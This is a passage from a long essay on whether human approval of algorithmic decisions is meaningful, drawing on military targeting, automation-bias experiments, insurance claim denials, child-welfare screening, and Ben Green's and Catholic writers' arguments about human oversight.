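The Israeli military disputed the officers' account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the legal definitions. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people checked it, and outsiders cannot see the records that could settle the matter. If the officers' account is accurate, in practice the military delegated decisions to the software, and the rule requiring independent examination was largely not followed.

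An older case is better documented because the military investigated it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In a later review, the US Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

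### Does a ban reach this software?

A ban on autonomous weapons, as they are usually defined, would not cover Lavender, because Lavender did not fire weapons itself. A country could sign a complete ban and still have an officer click through a list of 37,000 names. The talks that begin after November's agreement will probably have the same limit, because the members agreed to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what such an instrument would mean for "algorithmic warfare". The director of Stop Killer Robots counts AI in the targeting cycle as autonomous weapons technology, so campaigners at least will press for a wider scope.

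Some of the Holy See's wording goes beyond the ban it demands. The 2015 paper covers weapons that are "not completely autonomous" if people can lose effective control of them. The mission also warned of leaders so dazzled by their machines, and so unable to keep up with them, that "the decider decides not to decide anymore", which fits the officer with 20 seconds very well. But the proposed ban concerned weapon systems, and an army could insist that a database isn't one.

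*Magnifica Humanitas* offers a better way to judge the use of AI in war. In paragraphs 197 to 200, Leo sets three criteria: responsibility, time for moral judgment, and the protection of civilians. He also asks that decisions be traceable and remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". These requirements apply whether a machine or a person fires.

The time criterion applies most directly, because twenty seconds may be enough to check that a target is male, but not to ask why the software chose him, whether he has lent his phone to his brother, or who else sleeps in the house. "Self-aware" presumably adds that the officer must know he is making a decision. An officer who thinks he is only rubber-stamping the software's choice doesn't meet that condition, however much time he takes.

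A fixed minimum, such as ten minutes for every target, would be a mistake, though. A soldier who meets an armed man in a doorway has about a second, and no one thinks he must wait. The Patriot crew had only a minute because a real missile would have arrived by then. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the hurry came largely from pressure for more targets, and many of the men on the list were at home with their families when the bombs fell. It makes sense to condemn an army's haste unless the enemy forced it. On that reading, the criterion would count against the reported use of Lavender. It would be less severe on the Patriot crew, but their superiors would still have to explain why they trained the crew to trust the software instead of to spot its errors.

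Besides time, an officer needs information to judge a strike. If his screen shows only a name and a score, he cannot judge it even with two hours to spend. Traceability can help show whether he exercised judgment if the record includes what he opened and how long he spent on it. A record of his approval alone only identifies someone to blame.

The protection of civilians has to be a separate criterion because a person can review a strike carefully and still approve something terrible. +972's sources also said that the army had at first allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the army said that it assessed every strike individually and did not attack when the expected harm was excessive. If there was such an allowance, people set it, and an officer could have spent a whole day studying the complete file on each man and still have killed 15 of his relatives and neighbours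 within the rules.

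## Does a person who approves an algorithm's advice really decide?

Armies seldom publish what their officers saw before approving a strike, so outsiders can't say how often an officer would have approved whatever the software proposed. But psychologists who study pilots and doctors can deliberately show them a wrong recommendation and see who follows it. This is close to asking what Jonas, the loan officer, would have done with Marta's file if the screen had shown "approve".

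Much of the research goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when a gauge or the map required a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate.

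The aid failed to report six events that needed a response. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed only 3%. On six other occasions, the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed them about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% on average when it was 94%. They still followed the aid, even though they had an accurate gauge on the same screen. This is discouraging for a bank that hopes to keep Jonas alert by reminding him that the software makes mistakes.

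Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped with ordinary events and did harm when it failed. A bank that looked only at its total errors would want such an aid, but the lower total would not help a customer whose case was one of the failures.

Professionals, like students, can act on a computer's warning even when they know it isn't enough. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka suggested that people take the route of least effort,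 work less hard when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose Jonas carefully checks his first 50 recommendations and finds every one correct. He has learned something true about the software, and he can reasonably check the next 50 less carefully. But he will then also be less careful when a recommendation is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions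 therefore led even the experts to misrate many mammograms that they could probably have rated correctly.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an actual AI product. A real product that erred in 12 cases out of 40 would soon lose its users' trust. The figures are good evidence that advice can lead an expert away from the right answer, but they don't measure how many mammograms hospitals misread.

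Lack of time may also lead people to accept wrong advice, though the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. Time pressure left that rate about the same but made the resulting estimates worse. The 7% understates the influence of wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the software was right or agreed with the expert. Good advice corrected an expert's mistake only 29 times, so these changes of mind did more harm than good.

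Advice is harder to disagree with when the reasons for it are opaque. If Jonas doesn't know how the software arrived at a 71% chance of repayment, he can't tell whether it has already counted the payment Marta missed two years ago. Whether he marks her down for it or forgives it, he could be counting it twice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

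Fear of blame may also lead Jonas to follow the software. If he follows a wrong recommendation to refuse Marta, nobody is likely to find out, because a borrower who never gets a loan can't show that she would have repaid it. If he overrules the software and she stops paying, the bank has a bad loan that he approved. Even a conscientious man could notice that the second mistake is more likely to get him into trouble.

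Managers can make this pressure explicit. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes an investigation of the American insurer UnitedHealth by the health news site STAT, which reportedly found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A clinician could still recommend another week for a frail patient, but she would miss her target.

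UnitedHealth has called the tool "a guide", and its Optum subsidiary denies using it to make coverage decisions. If the 1% target existed as STAT described it, though, staff could hardly depart from the tool's projections, and "guide" understates its influence. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, reports that in March 2026 a federal magistrate ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents in a lawsuit over the tool.

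### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

Unlike the cockpit aid, language models can generate fluent arguments for their mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

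The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received correct advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This is a large difference for people trained to spot such errors, but part of it may not be due to deference. A doctor who rejected every planted error and worked the cases out alone might still score lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. An ideal comparison would therefore also have included doctors who received no advice.

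A simulated study summarised in the same review of medical education compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI support. They were much more likely to decide accurately when the AI's advice was correct, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a better design for seeing who defers to the software. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions before they saw the software's answer and the sources it cited, and could then keep or change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

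In 48 of those decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the software had offered a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%, so they were not simply approving whatever the software advised. But their resistance depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the software's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

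These doctors exercised judgment in weighing the evidence, but the software had selected that evidence. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference, because a doctor who already has some doubt about her answer may be more willing to see support for another one. Every doctor in the study also had to write down an answer first. Ordinary clinics don't require this, and a doctor who has written down an answer may be less likely to change it.

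Two other trials give more reason for optimism. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without AI assistance. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from following it. That is 0.2% of all assisted observations, which is low partly because the software seldom erred. The 12 cases are 10% of the wrong outputs, still far below the 65% of Skitka's students.

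The other trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, took place in real clinics and tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. If doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes might reveal which patients had used it. The researchers could identify those patients from the notes little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This counts against wholesale copying, although the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

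### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

Experiments usually give people enough time to judge if they choose to, but some workplaces apparently haven't. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica obtained documents showing that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

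According to a lawsuit described by Healthcare Dive, Cigna's PxDx system flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors then approved the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said that handling 50 claims took ten seconds.

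Cigna said that PxDx did not use AI and was built to speed up the approval of certain routine claims. It may well be true that PxDx did not use AI, but that matters little here, because a simple list of rules can decide a claim as fully as a neural network can. A more promising argument for Cigna is that comparing a procedure with a list is clerical work and needs no doctor. But then the company should have asked regulators to let it refuse such claims automatically, because under the existing rules a patient could reasonably believe that a doctor had considered her case.

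If the documents are accurate, the doctors' approval was a plain case of de facto delegation, because nobody can open a file, read it and weigh it in 1.2 seconds. No psychological theory is needed to explain the delegation, and it would have been delegation even if PxDx had never made a mistake.

Longer reviews are harder to assess. An article carried by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve expensive treatment in advance, 200 times as long as the average PxDx denial. Yet Day, who reviewed cases for the company, recalled colleagues complaining, "We can't do these cases in four minutes", at least not well. In four minutes, a doctor can read a summary and may catch a glaring error. Whether she really decides the case probably depends on how complicated it is and on what happens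 to her if she takes longer.

### Screeners and judges who overruled the score

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each call from 1 to 20, according to the risk that the children would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. A technical fault, discovered later, made the software produce wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived to see whether the screeners had followed the wrong scores.

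The screeners took the software seriously but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the calls they chose afterwards matched the risk scores more closely. The software labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. But screeners investigated only 66% of the calls with this label, and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

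Screeners did even better with children whose risk the software had understated. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, because when social workers visited, more than half of the families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. Screeners were worse at noticing overstated scores, except at the very top of the scale.

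De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The screeners heard the call themselves and could look up the county's records, which held the correct information even when the software had misread it. They had also learned to do the work before the software existed, so people hired later might not do as well. And the software displayed only a score, without an explanation that could have led them to rely less on the original records.

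Perhaps no screener ever thought "this score is wrong". They may have formed their own view of each call and treated the score as one consideration among several. That would be an even better result, because this is how decision support is supposed to work. Jonas cannot work this way, because he has only two minutes and a file that leaves out Marta's delivery contract.

The county's experience also complicates the point about blame. Screeners had to justify an override to a supervisor, which ought to have discouraged them, yet they overrode a third of the mandatory labels. Presumably they worried more about failing to protect a child than about explaining themselves to a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which having to answer to other people reduced automation bias. Accountability may therefore encourage officers to defer to the algorithm if they must explain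 only their overrides, but to examine the case themselves if they must explain bad outcomes.

Judges have also shown considerable independence. American courts introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial in the hope of jailing fewer people, but the scores had little or no effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this largely to wide variation in how closely judges followed them. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

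Those judges had the final say in the sense Pope Francis wanted, and some used it unfairly. In Maryland, by contrast, when human error produced mistaken sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount the ones that were too severe and were more willing to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. So a judge's freedom to depart from a recommendation can lead to prejudiced or merciful decisions, and an override rate doesn't show which.

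People who defer to advice selectively can also appear to be judging independently. In two experiments on advice in the public sector, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of who or what made the prediction. A person who accepts advice when it suits her prejudice is in a sense deciding, but without much of the practical wisdom that Francis had in mind.

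Training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a sample from the US Military Academy less susceptible to it than the general public. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that approval often becomes a formality when people lack independent information, have learned to expect correct advice, or have little reason to look further, but not the claim that it is always one.

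### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Even a reviewer who thinks hard can make the results worse, because she will sometimes overturn a correct output. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors she misses are *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the new errors she introduces are (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

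*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose Jonas reviews 1,000 applications for a bank, using software that gets 10% of them wrong. He corrects 20% of the software's 100 errors, leaving 80, and overturns 3% of its 900 correct outputs, adding 27. The bank ends up with 107 wrong decisions, an error rate of 10.7%, and would have made fewer mistakes without him. If he caught 60% of the errors instead, he would leave 40 and add 27, and the rate would fall to 6.7%.

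The table gives these invented figures and a few others. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly.

| Software's error rate (*e*) | Share of errors caught (*d*) | Share of correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Final error rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 3% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
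| 2% | 60% | 3% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

A reviewer reduces errors only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the software errs 10% of the time and the reviewer spoils 3% of its correct outputs, she has to catch more than 27% of its errors to reduce the total. Her own mistakes matter more as the software improves. If it errs only 2% of the time, the same reviewer adds more errors than she removes even if she catches every one of the software's mistakes, as the last row shows.

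The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. A reviewer who catches only one error in five might catch the five worst, such as a transposed digit that turns a small debt into a huge one. The formula also leaves out anything Marta gains from talking with Jonas. But anyone who defends human approval as a safety measure needs to know roughly what *d* and *f* are, and most institutions don't.

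*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Overall, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a medium to large gain, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is the arrangement that most religious documents favour.

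The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI on their own, giving them its advice produced a result better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both effects appeared in one of the experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

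Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. This is plausible and fits the Allegheny County screeners, who knew their job before they had a score to consult. People who know birds have a high *d* and a low *f* in the formula, but people who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the software has misjudged one.

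These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, so some of the details may change. But the update found the same pattern in papers that barely overlap with the earlier ones.

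The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though this doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the task. A bank might have the software check Marta's figures and leave Jonas to ask about her plans, instead of having both judge the whole application.

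*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several medical trials with similar findings, including a 2026 trial that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. In both arrangements, doctors diagnosed more accurately than with conventional resources, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. An earlier trial found that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. Those doctors apparently made little use of the good advice available to them, which is the opposite failure from automation bias.

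Psychologists call this opposite failure algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes. It matters for the religious argument because it shows that keeping people in charge can also do harm. For example, if a doctor ignores a system's correct diagnosis, she has decided for herself, but her patient is worse off.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results from people working with two older language models. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised their performance by 16 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o raised it by 24. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. The paper attributes the gains to people's skill in getting useful material from the model and checking it for errors. Jonas's job is very different because he receives a finished verdict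 and can only accept or reject it.

On accuracy alone, the case for human approval is strongest where people are still better than the software or know things that it doesn't. Where the software is clearly better, a person with the last word will on average make the results somewhat worse. Pope Francis seems to have held that authority over another person's fate belongs with people. Someone who shares that view can accept the worse results as worth bearing, but would have to give up the common argument that a human check makes the decision safer.

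### What does a low override rate prove?

A low override rate could mean that reviewers approve advice without judging it, or that the software is good, since even a perfect reviewer would rarely overrule good software. Jonas's 98 agreements in 100 could have either explanation. Yet critics often cite a low rate as proof that nobody is judging, and companies cite it as proof that their software works.

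Two rows of the table show the difficulty. Suppose Jonas and a colleague each overrule 4.7% of the outputs of software that errs 10% of the time. Jonas catches 20% of the errors but wrongly overrules 3% of the correct outputs, so his decisions are slightly worse than the software's. His colleague catches 47% of the errors and overrules no correct outputs, which cuts the errors almost in half. Their manager would see no difference between them in the override rates.

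To tell them apart, the manager needs to know which outputs were wrong, and in lending she often never finds out. She can see which approved borrowers stopped paying, but not which rejected ones would have paid. Insurance customers can at least appeal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a claim from the lawsuit against Cigna that about 80% of the denials customers appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are presumably the most likely to appeal, so the rate could be much lower if every denial were appealed.

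According to PBS, American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. An insurer could therefore truthfully report that almost none of its denials were reversed, even though hardly any had been reviewed a second time.

Other evidence can show whether a person is judging when the override rate can't. The doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim and didn't open the file, so they can't have been judging, however often they overrode the system. The screeners in Allegheny County had the records and some time, and their overrides clustered where the scores were wrong, so they evidently were judging. Jonas falls somewhere between these cases. If he opens Marta's file, has the means to learn about her contract, and still signs 98 recommendations in 100, the only way for the bank to find out whether he is deciding is to test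 him, as Skitka did, with some recommendations it knows to be wrong.

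## Does requiring a human final decision lend legitimacy to automation?

The legitimation objection is that requiring human approval can do harm by making bad automation look acceptable. For example, a bank that has never tested Jonas can still truthfully tell its customers that a loan officer approves every decision, which would make the software easier to defend to a regulator or a newspaper.

The argument owes most to Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, was writing about governments, but his reasoning applies to banks and hospitals too. It has four premises:

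1. Reviewers often can't correct the system's mistakes.
2. A rule requiring review leads the public to believe that they can.
3. Institutions therefore adopt systems that they could not otherwise defend.
4. When a system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who chose it.

If all four are true, Marta might be better off without the rule, because people would then look harder at the software itself.

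### What Green found in 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

An agency can get round the word "solely" by adding a clerk who signs whatever the software produces. In *Humanwashing*, a title that echoes "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They argue that when a law exempts systems in which a person plays some part, organisations gain by describing their systems that way without explaining further. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its judgment on SCHUFA's scores, but OQ had to go to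 court first, which few rejected borrowers will do.

Green's best example of the appeal to discretion is a criminal case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. A judge had sentenced Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

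Green calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to a judge if it may never change one. The court has a partial defence, since a surprising score might prompt a judge to reread the file and find a good reason of her own to change her mind. But the court defended this sentence by saying the score had made no difference to it, which does not justify showing judges the score.

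Officials elsewhere have also praised an algorithm and then played down its influence. Austria's employment service promoted its software for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when people objected, it described the software as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County said its child-welfare score would have few unintended bad effects because workers would use their own discretion. The county was at least partly right, since its screeners did override many wrong scores. From the two agencies' statements alone, an outsider could not have told which staff were really using their own judgment.

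### Do the premises hold?

The evidence on reviewers supports "often" in the first premise, but not Green's stronger claim that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they learn that a human takes part in the decision. It counts this in favour of human oversight because the EU wants the public to trust AI. But that trust is misplaced if the human can't really judge. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and warns that a record of human review may be poor evidence that an organisation could have stopped any harm.

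The third premise has the least support. The Loomis case fits it well, because the court said its approval depended on judges' discretion. But Green relies on individual cases here and doesn't compare governments that require human oversight with similar ones that don't. Without that requirement, some agencies might still have bought the same software and defended it as cheap.

Whether the rule does harm also depends on what would have happened without it. If states had not required a doctor's review, Cigna could presumably have let its software refuse claims by itself, rather than having doctors approve the refusals in batches. So the rule did not make the automation possible, though it did make it harder for patients to see. The objection is strongest where lawmakers settled for a human signature when they might otherwise have banned a system or examined it properly.

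Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system more respectable. Suppose a city uses facial recognition to track people who attend protests. An officer who removes every false match makes the surveillance more accurate, and the city can then cite his care when critics say it shouldn't be tracking protesters at all.

### The operator as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

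One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured its level directly, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The President's commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and workers trying to clear it had set off the accident.

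In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, causing the autopilot to disengage. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Elish accepts that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she objects that American news reports gave it much more attention than they gave the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other planes.

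Green describes a more recent case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was surely careless, but a chief who gives busy detectives such unreliable matches should expect some wrongful arrests.

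Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was held responsible. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident.

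If she is right, the fourth premise fits plane crashes better than loans. Nobody reports on Marta's refusal, so probably nobody takes the blame for it. Jonas becomes the crumple zone only if a journalist discovers that the bank has been turning away couriers for years and the bank needs a careless employee to blame. Either way, the manager who set the cut-off and allowed two minutes per file is unlikely to be blamed.

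### Whom does "ultimate responsibility" protect?

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* assigns "ultimate responsibility" to human decision-makers. Elish quotes a similar American aviation rule, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" a plane and has final authority over it. She comments that automation has spread control among many parties while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

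If "decision-makers" means the people who sign decisions, the note exposes Jonas to blame. It does give Marta someone to complain to, but if Jonas can't reopen her file or question the cut-off, he can offer her little more than an apology. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), oversight is real only if people can override the system without harming their careers, and Jonas has reason to doubt that he could.

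The dicasteries also hold users responsible for "the power they have delegated", which can be read in Jonas's favour. He never had the power to decide how the bank would assess borrowers, so he can't have delegated it. The board had that power and gave it to the software. But the same sentence begins by referring to people who use AI for a task and follow its results, as Jonas did.

Some religious commentators have used riskier wording. In Arocho Esteves's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a reminder of ‘moral responsibility’ in AI oversight, expert says*, the theologian David Kirchhoffer calls for human oversight at key decision points and says that moral responsibility "should rest with these agents". He was worried about people surrendering responsibility to machines. But a software company could put his sentence in its contracts to make the customer's staff responsible for every failure.

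Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church's *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility* warns that automation makes it unclear who is answerable and concludes that human actors must remain identifiable. Jonas is clearly identifiable, since his signature is on every file.

Theologians who raise the full legitimation objection are hard to find. Religious writers usually fear that a machine will replace people in making decisions, and much less often that a person's involvement will excuse whoever bought the machine. Alexander Filipović (2025), a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, comes fairly close in an essay on *Antiqua et Nova*, where he regrets that the note lacks a political perspective and says too little about how to get from ethics to design. Among religious bodies, the World Council of Churches came closest when it signed the joint statement on AI in warfare, which does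 not accept human approval as a sufficient safeguard.

Two passages in Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* bear on this objection. He warns that when algorithms exclude vulnerable people, a "veneer of neutrality and objectivity" makes it hard to object. Leo attributes this veneer to the machine, whereas Green worries about the one a human decision-maker provides. The Austrian employment service used both. Later, in discussing subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves, Leo says that communities must be able to make choices and corrections. He contrasts this with "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere", a phrase that describes Jonas's job well, although Leo wasn't writing about loan officers.

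### What can religious writers reply?

Defenders of the teaching can point out that "a person must decide" states a duty. If Jonas signs without reading, he and the bank have broken the rule, but that doesn't refute it, just as speeding doesn't refute a speed limit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks automation bias shows the teaching is false. Green, however, is concerned with how institutions use such a rule. Drivers can't satisfy a speed limit by signing a form, but a Catholic hospital could produce a doctor's signature for every treatment and say it had obeyed *Antiqua et Nova*.

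They can also reply that they never meant the operator to bear the blame alone. The dicasteries write that responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share it. Leo wants responsibility defined at every stage, including design. According to Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti insists that technologists must not hide behind the complexity of a "black box". So it is unfair to accuse the religious texts as a whole of making scapegoats of clerks. But people rarely quote them in full, and after a scandal it is much easier to find Jonas's signature than to determine how much blame belongs to a software designer who left the company three years ago. The Therac-25 case suggests that a slow, independent investigation helps operators more than a general statement that responsibility is shared.

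The strongest reply is that without Jonas, Marta would have nobody to appeal to. Green agrees that simply removing the human would be wrong. But the person who hears an appeal needn't be the one who approved the refusal. If the software decided all 240 of Jonas's daily files and 12 applicants appealed, he could spend 40 minutes on each appeal instead of two on each file. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone outside the normal chain of decisions who can step in to correct it, so someone who has to click "approve" on every case isn't an overseer. By this definition, Jonas would start overseeing the software when he moved from approving every file to hearing appeals.

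However, the 228 applicants who did not appeal would get no human attention, and some of them would have had good cases. Green notes that a right to human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know how to use that right. An appeals desk would satisfy someone who wants accountability and a way to correct mistakes, but not someone who believes that no person should lose a livelihood until another person has considered the case.

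### Green's alternative

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual decision to the decision to use software at all. An agency would first have to justify the software in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, and software could make most of the decisions that need little discretion if it had proved reliable. In the mixed cases, people would keep deciding alone unless experiments showed that the software helped them.

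If the plan relied on human reviewers, the agency would have to test them beforehand and keep monitoring them afterwards. Ideally, it would test members of the public first and then the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the published report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

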